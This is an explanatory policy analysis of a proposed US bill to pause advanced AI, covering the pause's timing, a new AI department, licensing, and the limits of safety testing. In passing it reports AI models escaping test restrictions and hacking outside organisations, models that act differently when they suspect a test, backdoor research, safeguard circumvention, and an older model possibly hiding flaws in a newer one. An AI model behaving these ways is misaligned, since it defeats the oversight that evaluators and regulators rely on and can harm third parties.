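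The remaining traits are less clear-cut. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To show that the model "displays" this trait, a prosecutor would need better evidence, such as a trial in which people with the model produce better plans than people with only a search engine. In 2025, researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built a coding agent that rewrote its own program and raised its score on a set of software problems from 20% to 50%, but the parameters of the language model inside it never changed. Whether this counts as self-modification of "its own functions" depends on whether the system is the model or the whole program.

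Schlangen's conclusion therefore holds for at least some leading models, though it is better supported for deception and hacking than for automation. If the ban means what it appears to mean, the department could not give those models a charter, however good its safety rules were.

### The sponsors' answer

Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI predates Schlangen's article by two months and concerns the pause, not what stays banned afterward. It offers reassurance about specialized medical systems, which need not have any of the six traits, but a general-purpose chatbot that a hospital uses could still fall under the precursor ban.

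The sponsors could also accept the criticism and defend the result. Casar said in September that AI models were already "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. On that view, a law that took today's leading models off the market would be working as intended. But it would be much more drastic than "pause" suggests, and the sponsors would need to tell voters so.

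Developers might be able to keep some models legal by removing the traits. They can filter weapons research out of the training data with a modest loss to the model's other abilities. Hacking is harder to separate, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair or exploit it. Automated research depends largely on programming ability, which many customers pay for. Deception may be the hardest to remove completely, because a model that can write a convincing story about a liar can also write convincing lies.

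In November, Casar began promoting a narrower ban. He posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Sanders–Casar bill, but according to Reason, the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. Narayanan, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, also thinks a closed loop of self-improvement is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or a compute threshold. Such a ban would let the department approve a chatbot that can bluff or find software flaws, as long as people still directed the building of its successor.

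## How the pause would start and end

The ban on superintelligence would last until Congress repealed it, but the pause would end once the government met certain conditions. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar say the pause would last until the new regulator is "up and running and has established clear rules and model review processes". Accounts of the September 23 text differ slightly on the conditions. Roll Call reports that the department would have to exist and issue safety rules, as does *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Stan reports that the department would also have to be "fully staffed".

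These versions could produce very different end dates. A department can exist from the day its secretary takes the oath, but hiring everyone it needs could take a year or more. It might never be literally "fully staffed", because people are always leaving large organizations. If the statute uses those words, it needs to define them, for example by listing the senior posts the department must fill.

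### The first day

The pause would start at once, according to Stan. That would normally be the day the president signs the bill, because American laws take effect on enactment unless Congress sets another date. In a September 3 release from his office, Sanders also proposed to "immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI".

An immediate start implies that the pause would cover any system with enough training compute, without an official first having to find that system dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models that the government deems too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Under that bill, companies could carry on until they received an order.

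The sponsors' approach makes more sense if officials are likely to notice a danger too late. According to Sanders's release, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their restrictions that summer. OpenAI was in a much better position to notice than any agency.

Companies would also have warning of the pause. A bill usually spends months in Congress, and the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. In ten days, a company with 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. The more likely the bill was to pass, the more reason companies would have to start a large run early. Congress could bar them from using models they had rushed to finish, but it could not punish them for training those models before the bill became law, because the Constitution forbids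 retroactive criminal laws.

### The work that would stop

Sanders and Casar's first summary doesn't list the activities the pause would stop, though the statute may. If the statute doesn't either, companies would have to work out for themselves what they could still do, and would risk prison if they got it wrong.

A company in the middle of a training run would first need to know whether the pause required it to stop. Under the data center bill Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March (S. 4214), construction "may not commence or proceed", so builders would have to abandon half-finished sites. Similar wording in the pause would stop any run that had already passed 10^25 operations. A run at 6 × 10^24 could presumably continue until it reached that threshold.

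A developer could stop training a model without losing its work, because developers regularly save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, and can resume from the latest one. The main cost would be idle hardware. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, though the developer could recover some of this by using the chips to serve customers. It might also declare the latest checkpoint finished and start selling it. A pause that covered only development would not prevent this, and could encourage companies to release models before they had finished testing them.

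Updates to released models pose a harder problem, because some of them fix safety flaws. When users find a way to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot, the developer often trains the model further so that it refuses. If all further training counts as development, the company would have to rely on separate software that filters questions and answers. Congress could exempt safety fixes, but it would need to define them narrowly. Training a model to follow instructions better can make it both safer and more useful, and a company would be tempted to describe any update as a safety fix.

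If the pause covered only development, companies would probably keep using their existing models internally. Those models could write code and design experiments, and researchers could test the results on models below the threshold. The pause would then stop the largest training runs while much of the research behind them continued. Critics of pauses call the result an overhang, in which better methods and more chips accumulate during the pause and progress jumps when it ends. Barring companies from using their own advanced models for AI research would reduce the overhang, but inspectors would have to monitor how employees used models that the companies could still legally sell.

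Safety research would be affected unevenly.

Researchers could presumably still examine a finished model's parameters or test its behavior, since neither requires training. Other experiments do. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to behave badly when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, then found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behavior. Under the pause, researchers could do such work on small models but perhaps not on advanced ones. Sanders and Casar want their agency to supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which often means training the model further, so they presumably intend some exception.

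An exception would also help address Anthropic's worry that a developer that stops alone loses the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. If every American developer stopped, their best models would stay the same for a while, and researchers could study them in that time.

The sponsors' summary applies the penalties to "any person or entity", which may not include the military. American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court applied in 2019 in *Return Mail v. Postal Service*. "Entity" might be broad enough to include the Pentagon, but a judge could hesitate to stop a military program because of one general word. The penalties would cover private contractors by default, and the Pentagon gets its most capable language models from private companies, so Congress would need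 to say whether a company may train an advanced model for the military that it may not train for anyone else. An exemption could keep the largest training runs going on government contracts, while refusing one would lose votes among members worried about China.

### Who would declare the pause over

Stan, Roll Call and Cappelletti describe the conditions for ending the pause, but not who would certify that they had been met or by what date. The sponsors' first summary doesn't settle either point. If the statute doesn't give anyone that job, a company that believed the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed could resume training and defend its view in court. Few executives would risk 20 years in prison, so most would wait for that department or the Justice Department to announce that the pause was over.

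Congress has written clearer end conditions into other laws. The 2010 law that repealed "don't ask, don't tell", the ban on openly gay people serving in the military, did not take effect until 60 days after the president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had certified that the armed forces were ready. They did so in July 2011, seven months after the law's enactment, and the ban ended that September. A similar clause for the pause could require signatures from the AI department's secretary and the head of the advisory board, so that a political appointee could not end it alone.

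Deadlines would help too. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Congress gives the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for advanced AI. That deadline is realistic partly because the Energy Department already exists. Agencies often miss such deadlines, but a deadline gives a court something definite to enforce. Federal judges can order an agency to take a legally required step that it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. When the statute sets no date, judges tend to give agencies a lot of time.

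Congress would have some influence even if the bill gave it no formal role. The Senate could reject the president's nominee for secretary, and either chamber could block funding for staff. But Congress could not give itself the power to end the pause by a vote of one or both chambers alone. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that such a decision must be made as a law is, passed by both chambers and presented to the president.

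### How long the pause might last

The last three Cabinet departments that Congress created from scratch on paper all opened within seven months:

| Department | President signed the law | Department opened | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | August 4, 1977 | October 1, 1977 | 58 |
| Education | October 17, 1979 | May 4, 1980 | 200 |
| Homeland Security | November 25, 2002 | January 24, 2003 | 60 |

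Most of Homeland Security's component agencies joined on March 1, 2003, 96 days after the president signed the law.

These figures are too optimistic for an AI department, which would have less to build on. Energy took over several agencies with about 20,000 employees, Education inherited most of its programs from a larger department, and Homeland Security combined all or part of 22 agencies. The government's existing AI testing center, in the Commerce Department, is tiny by comparison. The new department would also compete for staff with companies that pay AI researchers far more than the government can.

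The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, may be a better guide, since Congress created it in 2010 with new powers as well as inherited ones. It opened a year after President Obama signed the law, but without a director, because Senate Republicans had said they would block any nominee until Congress changed the bureau's structure. Obama appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012, almost 18 months after signing the law, during what he considered a Senate recess. The Senate did not confirm Cordray until July 2013.

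A government can hire quickly in an emergency. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave the new Transportation Security Administration a year to put federal screeners in airports, and the agency hired more than 50,000 people in time. But people who can evaluate a frontier AI model are scarce, while airport screeners need only weeks of training.

Confirming a secretary can take from days to many months. The Senate approved the first energy secretary almost immediately and the first education secretary about six weeks after the president signed the law. Under President Biden, confirmation took an average of about six months across all posts that need Senate approval, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce.

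Writing the rules would probably take longest. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Emergency powers can shorten this considerably. In October 2006, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to issue security rules for high-risk chemical plants within six months. The department did so the following April through an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency has finished responding to comments.

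The two timelines here are illustrations, not forecasts. Both assume that the bill becomes law on July 1, 2027, and that the pause ends on Stan's terms, with a fully staffed department and clear rules.

| Step | Fast timeline | Slow timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Pause begins | July 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |
| Secretary takes office | Mid-August 2027, as quickly as at Education | February 2029, slightly slower than at the consumer bureau |
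| Department opens | October 1, 2027 | August 2029 |
| Safety rules take effect | April 1, 2028, six months after opening | August 2033, four years after opening |
| Department is fully staffed | July 1, 2028, a year after enactment | Before August 2033 |
| Length of the pause | 12 months | 6 years and 1 month |

The fast timeline depends on a cooperative president, a willing Senate and permission to issue interim rules. A long fight over the first secretary would be enough to cause the slow one. Lawsuits could lengthen either.

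Companies could not resume training as soon as the pause ended, because they would first have to obtain charters and submit pre-development plans. The Department of Homeland Security wrote its chemical plant rules in six months, but more than five years later it was only beginning to approve the plants' security plans. A similar backlog could delay AI companies long after the pause officially ended.

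The pause would also become less effective the longer it lasted. At the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated, 10^25 operations would achieve after 12 months what had taken 2.8 × 10^25 at the start. After six years and one month, they would achieve what had taken more than 500 times as many. The pause might slow this progress by preventing large experiments, but would not stop it, because researchers could keep improving their methods on smaller models.

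### A president who never nominates a secretary

If the president signed the bill but never nominated a secretary, the department might never hire its staff or issue rules. The pause, though meant to be temporary, would then continue indefinitely without anyone having decided that advanced AI was too dangerous to build.

A court could do little directly to make a president nominate someone to lead the department. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803 that a nomination is "the sole act of the President, and is completely voluntary". Companies could sue the department for failing to write rules, but a judge cannot easily give orders to an agency with no one in charge.

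The president might appoint an acting secretary instead. The general law on vacancies covers an officer who "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a post no one has ever held. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, it avoided this problem by letting the president temporarily fill the top jobs with officials the Senate had already confirmed for other posts. It also gave the Treasury secretary interim authority to set up the consumer bureau. The AI bill could include either provision, but an acting official would still depend on a president who wants the department to work.

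A Senate majority that wanted the pause to continue could cause the same deadlock by refusing to confirm any nominee. From January 2017 until March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases, and thousands of appeals piled up.

Trump seems unlikely to prolong the pause on purpose. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call, and Sanders told Cappelletti he thought Trump was mainly worried about the economic effects of a slowdown. A president who opposed advanced AI would have more reason to leave the post empty, and one who disliked the new department and cared little about the companies waiting for it might too.

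The sponsors could reasonably prefer this failure to the alternative. If they are right about the danger, AI companies should stay paused when the government fails to prepare, just as a nuclear plant stays shut until its regulator licenses it. The pause would also give the AI industry a strong reason to lobby for a working regulator, which industries rarely do. But supporters who voted for a temporary pause could fairly complain if it lasted ten years because an office was vacant. A time limit would prevent that, but opponents could wait for it to expire. Congress could instead let another Senate-confirmed official, such as the commerce secretary, write the rules if the president had not nominated anyone within six months.

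### A president who ends the pause early

A president who wanted to end the pause could nominate a sympathetic secretary, borrow a few hundred employees from other agencies, declare the department fully staffed and issue a short rule. The rule could require every developer to sign a form stating that it had considered the risks, which would be perfectly clear but offer almost no protection.

The word "clear" therefore gives the public little protection. The wording in the sponsors' first summary is better because it requires rules and review processes "to ensure safe and secure development and deployment of AI". If the statute contains that purpose, someone could argue in court that a form does not ensure safety. Judges can strike down a rule when an agency has ignored an important part of the problem or given no sensible explanation for its choice. They can also reject a rule issued without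 public comment, unless the agency had a good reason to skip that step.

Whoever brought such a lawsuit would have to show a concrete and imminent injury, and federal courts may not accept fear of a future AI disaster as one. The case would also take months, if not years, while a leading company can finish a training run well above the threshold in under two weeks. Unless a judge suspended the rule during the case, companies might train several new models before the court struck it down. Even then, it would be unclear whether the pause resumed unless the statute specified this. One could read "until" to mean that the pause ends for good when the department first issues rules, or that it never ended because the rules were invalid.

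This failure looks more likely than an endless pause under a president with Trump's views. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He seems unlikely to sign the bill, though. The risk would be greater if Congress overrode his veto, or if a later president inherited the law before the department had finished its work.

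If the pause ended early, the bans on superintelligence and precursor characteristics would remain. Companies would still need charters, although appointees of the president who ended the pause would grant them. Congress could make an early exit harder by writing minimum standards into the statute or setting a minimum length for the pause. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which Sanders quotes at length in his data center bill, asked for a pause of "at least 6 months". A similar minimum would at least prevent a president from ending the pause within weeks.

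### The data center moratorium

The moratorium in Sanders's data center bill, S. 4214, would also begin on the date of enactment, but no agency could end it. Congress would have to pass one or more further laws, including a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium".

The bill also lists what those laws must achieve. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before their release. Workers would have to share in the economic gains, including through policies to prevent AI from displacing them. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive government subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs. Nearby communities would need the power to reject new data centers. In the meantime, the energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on existing data centers and could issue subpoenas and inspect them, but could not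 let construction resume.

The list has more political than legal force, since one Congress cannot bind the next. A later Congress could pass a law ending the moratorium even if none of the conditions had been met. But it would have to do so openly, and either the president would have to sign the law or Congress would have to override a veto. A president could not end the moratorium early without Congress. The need for a new law also makes an indefinite moratorium much more likely, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators could block construction for years.

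The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill is easier to end, which makes it more plausible as a temporary measure but also more dependent on the president's good faith. The sponsors could combine the two approaches by letting the department write the rules and requiring Congress to approve them before the pause ends. Supporters of the pause would then have to accept that a divided Congress might never vote on the rules.

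If Congress passed both bills, each would make up for some of what the other lacks. Stopping data center construction and upgrades would limit how many new chips companies could use when the pause ended. The new department's approval process might also satisfy the condition that the government review AI products before their release. But that process would not address electricity bills or union jobs, so companies could be allowed to train advanced models again years before they could build new data centers for that training.

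Neither bill makes the end of its restrictions depend on scientists learning how to control advanced AI. In the findings of S. 4214, Sanders cites a statement, signed by Hinton and Bengio, that calls for a ban on superintelligence "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Sanders and Casar went further by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence. For advanced systems below that level, the pause could end once a department and a set of rules were in place, even if scientists had made no progress on controlling them.

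## What the department would be and how it would approve AI systems

After the pause, the department would decide who could build advanced AI and which systems they could release. Stan describes the charters it would use, and Roll Call describes the pre-development plans and final approvals. Whether this protected people would depend on the department's independence from political and commercial pressure and on whether its tests could distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

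### The secretary, the offices and the advisory board

In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar gave the agency mostly policing duties. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". By September 23 they had added granting charters and working with the State Department on international agreements. The secretary would therefore need a testing laboratory, a licensing office, inspectors, lawyers to write rules and some diplomats. The first summary did not include a list of offices, a budget or staff numbers, though the bill may.

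Congress funds most departments through annual spending bills, so a hostile majority could deprive this one of money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all of its budget, a little under $1 billion a year, from the companies it regulates. If the AI department cost $1 billion a year and ten companies split that equally, each would pay $100 million. That is about seven times the cost of the chips for a single training run at the 10^25 threshold, so a flat fee would drive out all but the largest companies. A fee proportional to training compute would be fairer.

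The advisory board of AI experts would provide "independent scientific and technical advice", but the secretary would not have to follow it. In November 2020, for example, ten of the eleven outside experts on a panel advising the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted that the evidence did not show that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three panel members resigned.

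Congress gave the NRC's equivalent board a stronger role. By law, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews reactor applications and reports on them publicly, so the commissioners cannot bypass it or hide its objections. The AI bill's sponsors would need to say whether their board sees every application, whether it can publish a dissent and who appoints its members. Choosing members would be awkward because many of the people who best understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them.

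The department could take over the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The center has worked with companies through voluntary agreements. A transfer would give the department experienced testers on its first day, but companies might cooperate less with them once their findings could block a product. Tests for nuclear weapons knowledge would require help from the Energy Department, because the answers are classified.

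Other legislators have different designs. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* outlines a rival Republican draft with provisions on the Commerce center and on independent verification organizations. U.S. Congress' *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a House bill from June, would create a different department.

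Some people doubt that AI needs its own regulator. Forkast, a news site, describes a preference for applying each sector's existing rules, and quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that policymakers shouldn't treat every new technology "as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". Existing rules work well for an AI that reads X-rays, since the FDA already regulates medical devices, but they work badly for a general-purpose model that breaks out of a test, because at that point the model has no customers and belongs to no sector.

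### Cabinet rank and the president's control

A Cabinet secretary has direct access to the president and can argue with the defense and commerce secretaries as an equal. That would matter if the Pentagon wanted a model that the AI department considered unsafe. But the president can fire a secretary at any time and for any reason. The Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States* in 1926 that Congress could not require the Senate's consent to such a dismissal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020, it struck down a law that protected the single head of an agency from being fired without cause. Congress therefore could not make the AI secretary independent by writing protection from firing into the bill.

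An independent commission has several members, usually from both parties, who serve staggered terms. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress bar the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection has since weakened. In 2025 the Court let Trump remove members of several commissions while their lawsuits continued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, argued that December, his administration asked the Court to overrule the 1935 decision. Trump also fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025, although the law that created the commission lists the same three grounds for removal.

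A commission still has some advantages, whatever *Slaughter* leaves of the old rule. It needs a majority vote to approve anything, and members who lose the vote can publish a dissent. A president who wanted a favorable decision might have to replace several people, with the Senate confirming each successor. But a commission is slower, and voters find it harder to know whom to blame.

A president could misuse the department by telling it to approve everything, or by using it against a company that had fallen out of favor. In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A secretary who could withhold a charter would have much more power over a company than that label gave the Pentagon. A department is therefore an odd choice for sponsors who distrust both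 this president and the AI companies.

Congress could combine the two designs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission is part of the Energy Department, but the energy secretary cannot overrule its decisions on matters such as interstate electricity rates. An AI department could similarly contain a commission that decided on charters and approvals, while the secretary handled diplomacy and research.

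### One company's path to approval

Suppose a hypothetical company called Alder wants to train the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which would take 11 days on 100,000 H100 chips. Alder would face five stages:

| Stage | What the bill would require, as reported | What the statute or the rules would need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Alder must have one to build or sell advanced AI | What makes a company fit, and how long the charter lasts |
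| Pre-development plan | Alder submits it before building the model | What the plan contains, and whether the department can reject it |
| Training | The department monitors the model for dangerous capabilities | When Alder must report, and who can stop the run |
| Final approval | Alder needs it before public release | The tests, the required level of safety and the deadline |
| After release | Monitoring continues | Which incidents to report, and which updates need a new review |

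According to Roll Call, the department would write rules requiring the plan and the final approval. It would therefore probably decide much of the right-hand column through rulemaking, unless the sponsors settled it in the statute.

The secretary, or staff acting in the secretary's name, would presumably make the decisions. Where the statute set no deadline or appeal, the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work, would fill some of the gaps. It requires agencies to handle license applications within a reasonable time and briefly explain refusals, and it lets companies challenge the result in court. A judge would ask whether the department had considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly from it. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But the Supreme Court said in a 1983 nuclear case, *Baltimore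 Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Alder would therefore have a reasonable chance of winning a dispute over what "deploy" means, but a poor chance if the dispute was over whether its model was dangerous.

The charter would apply to Alder itself, whatever it planned to build. It could work like a bank charter. The federal office that charters national banks examines applicants' experience, capital and business plan before letting them open. For an AI company, the review might cover its computer security, its record of reporting accidents and its ability to shut down a system quickly. A company with weak security should be denied a charter even if its current model is harmless, because thieves could steal its next one, which might be dangerous.

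In its pre-development plan, Alder would state how much compute it intended to use, on what data, in which data center and with what safeguards, but it could not state what the finished model would be able to do. The department could compare the proposed run with earlier ones and ask Alder to predict the model's performance, but its decision would often rest on a guess. A cautious rule might let Alder proceed in steps but limit how far it could go beyond models that inspectors had already studied.

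Requiring a report midway through training could be a large burden because the schedule is so tight. If Alder stopped to test the model after each quarter of the run, the inspectors would get a new version every two or three days. If Alder had to wait 30 days for a decision at just one of these stops, its idle chips would cost $144 million at $2 per chip-hour, against about $50 million for the entire run. The company could recover part of that by using the chips for other work. Still, the department would do better to put inspectors inside the company, with live access to the results, than to send files back and forth. It would also need the power to stop a run within hours.

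It is unclear whether a company would need final approval before using a model internally. Roll Call reports that a company would need approval before "public deployment", while Cappelletti writes only that systems would need it before companies deployed them. If only public deployment counts, Alder could use thousands of copies of an unapproved model for its own research. If the precursor ban's definition of "deploy", which includes internal use, also applies to approval, Alder would have to wait. It should have to, because the summer's escapes all happened in testing.

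After release, the department would want reports of serious incidents, records of attempted misuse and notice of major changes. Reactor operators can make small changes without asking the NRC if the changes would raise risk no more than minimally, and a similar rule would spare Alder from seeking permission for every update. Its model could also become more capable without retraining. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that better prompting, tools and similar techniques often improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes as much as a twentyfold increase would. An approval based on what the model could do in March could therefore be out of date by September. If Alder published the model's weights, the department would have to judge every later modification in advance.

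### Drug approval and reactor licensing

Americans already accept advance approval for some dangerous products. The FDA and the NRC have done this work for decades, and Alder would find parts of both systems familiar:

| | New drugs (FDA) | Nuclear reactors (NRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the risky work begins | The company files its plan for human trials, and can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects | The company needs a construction permit, or a combined license to build and operate |
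| Standard | The drug works, and its benefits outweigh its risks | "Reasonable assurance" of adequate protection for the public |
| Who must prove it | The company | The company |
| Length of final review | A goal of ten months, or six for priority drugs, after a 60-day filing period | Often three years or more, though a 2025 executive order demands 18 months at most |
| After approval | The company reports side effects, and the FDA can require warnings or withdraw approval | Inspectors work at every plant and the NRC can shut it down |

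The difference in the first row matters for Alder's plan. If an overworked department missed its deadline, the training run would go ahead under the drug rule but stop under the nuclear rule. The nuclear rule better suits Sanders and Casar, who want caution by default.

The FDA and the NRC also apply different standards. The FDA approves chemotherapy drugs that can kill patients, because untreated cancer kills more of them. The NRC does not let a reactor skip a safety requirement just because the region needs cheap electricity. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar write about "safe and secure" AI, which resembles the nuclear standard. Weighing benefits against risks would be reasonable for a medical chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, but much harder to defend for a system that might help someone start a pandemic, because the people who die might never have used it.

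Critics of the FDA say its caution causes deaths that go uncounted. Officials face public anger if they approve a harmful drug, but patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it exists. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, and that there was little sign the remaining ones were better. His claim about quality looks doubtful, because when the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products introduced between 1938 and 1962, it found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. The FDA's defenders also point to thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Relatively few were American, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety.

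An approval process will not catch every danger. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and it stayed on sale for five years before Merck withdrew it over heart attacks and strokes. Careful review can be quick, though. In December 2020, the FDA authorized Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the company applied, because it had followed the trials closely from the start. Similarly, inspectors who had watched Alder's model throughout training could decide faster than inspectors who first saw it at the end.

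The NRC's critics have a stronger case about delay. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first application and submitted it at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished the safety review in August 2020, and the commission certified the design in January 2023. Defenders answer that no member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial reactor, and that poor construction management explains much of the industry's cost. The NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, after a review of just under four years, and the builders took more than a decade to finish both.

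Congress partly sided with the critics in 2024 when it told the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. Sanders was one of two senators who voted against the package that included this instruction, so he would probably be more willing than most of his colleagues to accept a slow AI regulator.

The speed of review matters more for AI. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a competitor who started at the end of a ten-month review could match Alder's model with about 42% of the compute. If the halving time were four months, the figure would be 18%. A model held for three years awaiting permission would be far out of date when it was released.

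Drug and reactor reviewers have the deeper advantage of knowing what they are measuring. A pill does not act differently because it is being tested, as an AI system might. Engineers can calculate how a reactor's fuel will heat up if a pump fails and check the answer with experiments. The AI department would ask companies for a kind of proof that nobody yet knows how to supply.

### What safety tests can establish

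A test can give good evidence that a model is dangerous but much weaker evidence that it is safe. If a model helps a tester plan a biological attack, it has that ability. A model that fails may still have the ability, because the tester may have prompted it poorly or the model may have held back.

One reason is the volume of use. Suppose inspectors hold n independent test conversations with Alder's model and see no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The inspectors can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 3/n. After 100,000 clean conversations, the rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which would allow 3,000 serious failures a day if customers held 100 million conversations daily. To lower that limit to one a day, the inspectors would need 300 million clean tests.

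Even that calculation holds only if customers behave like the testers, and some customers will try hard to break the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also found progress between two models released six months apart, as the time its experts needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. A department could write a useful rule without assuming that safeguards are unbreakable, for example by setting a minimum number of expert hours that they must withstand.

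Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on a brief outside examination of its Claude Opus 4.6 model by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehavior, but the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's true tendencies without a lot more work. Similarly, a drug trial would give the FDA no evidence that the drug works if patients improved only because they knew they were in a trial.

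The same report shows how quickly tests stop being useful. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous capability. The company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It is sensible to ask experts who use a model every day, but a regulator would be uneasy about approving a product based on the opinions of the applicant's staff.

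Tests can themselves be dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that the model that broke into Hugging Face also reached four other publicly available services, MeriTalk reports. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from the systems of outside testers and gained unauthorized access to three organizations. At Meta, a mistake in setting up a test gave a model internet access, and the model hacked another company. Some of the world's best-funded AI developers and their contractors made these errors. The new department would run many more such tests, and it could not assume that a government laboratory would contain a model any better.

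Tests establish so little about safety that many approvals would depend on who had the burden of proof. If Alder had to show that its model was safe, an honest department might have to refuse almost every frontier system, and the temporary pause would become close to a ban. Most models would pass if the department instead had to show that they were dangerous, because the tests would be inconclusive.

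A middle course is to require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which outsiders then look for flaws in. Alder might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it has the ability but safeguards would catch any attempt to use it. The second argument does not depend on trusting the model, but inspectors would have to attack the safeguards with the model's help and keep attacking them after release. A safety case would not prove that a system is harmless, but the department would at least have to state which risks it was accepting and on what evidence.

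### Whether the government could do the work

Someone has to scrutinize those arguments, and the government has few people who can. Congress allotted up to $10 million to the Commerce center's predecessor in 2024. The larger British institute, which has a similar job, had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025. The NRC has close to 3,000 employees for fewer than 100 operating commercial reactors.

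If companies submitted 60 advanced models a year and each needed ten reviewers for three months, the department would need 150 specialists for final approvals alone, not counting staff for charters, training runs or incidents. Kumar and Manning's forecast makes 60 a year plausible, although the pause would change the numbers.

A workforce of several hundred experts is small by federal standards but would be hard to hire. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just under $200,000, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress has made exceptions before, and since 2016 it has let the FDA pay some scientists up to $400,000, the president's salary. That would still be less than the companies pay, but many people have left them over safety concerns, and some would take a pay cut to do this job. The department would also need its own chips, or guaranteed time on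 someone else's, to run the models it tests.

AI could do some of the testing. It can write thousands of test questions overnight and read millions of lines of a model's output. But the most capable models for this work would come from the companies under review. If the department used Alder's last model to examine its next one, it would need some way to know that the older model was not hiding problems in the newer one.

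### The risk of capture

A regulator that cannot do its own work tends to rely on the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Economists say a regulator has been captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees, and a department short of AI experts would be easy to capture. It would recruit from the leading companies, and some of its officials would hope to work for them later. It would also depend on the companies' data and write rules that suited their way of building models.

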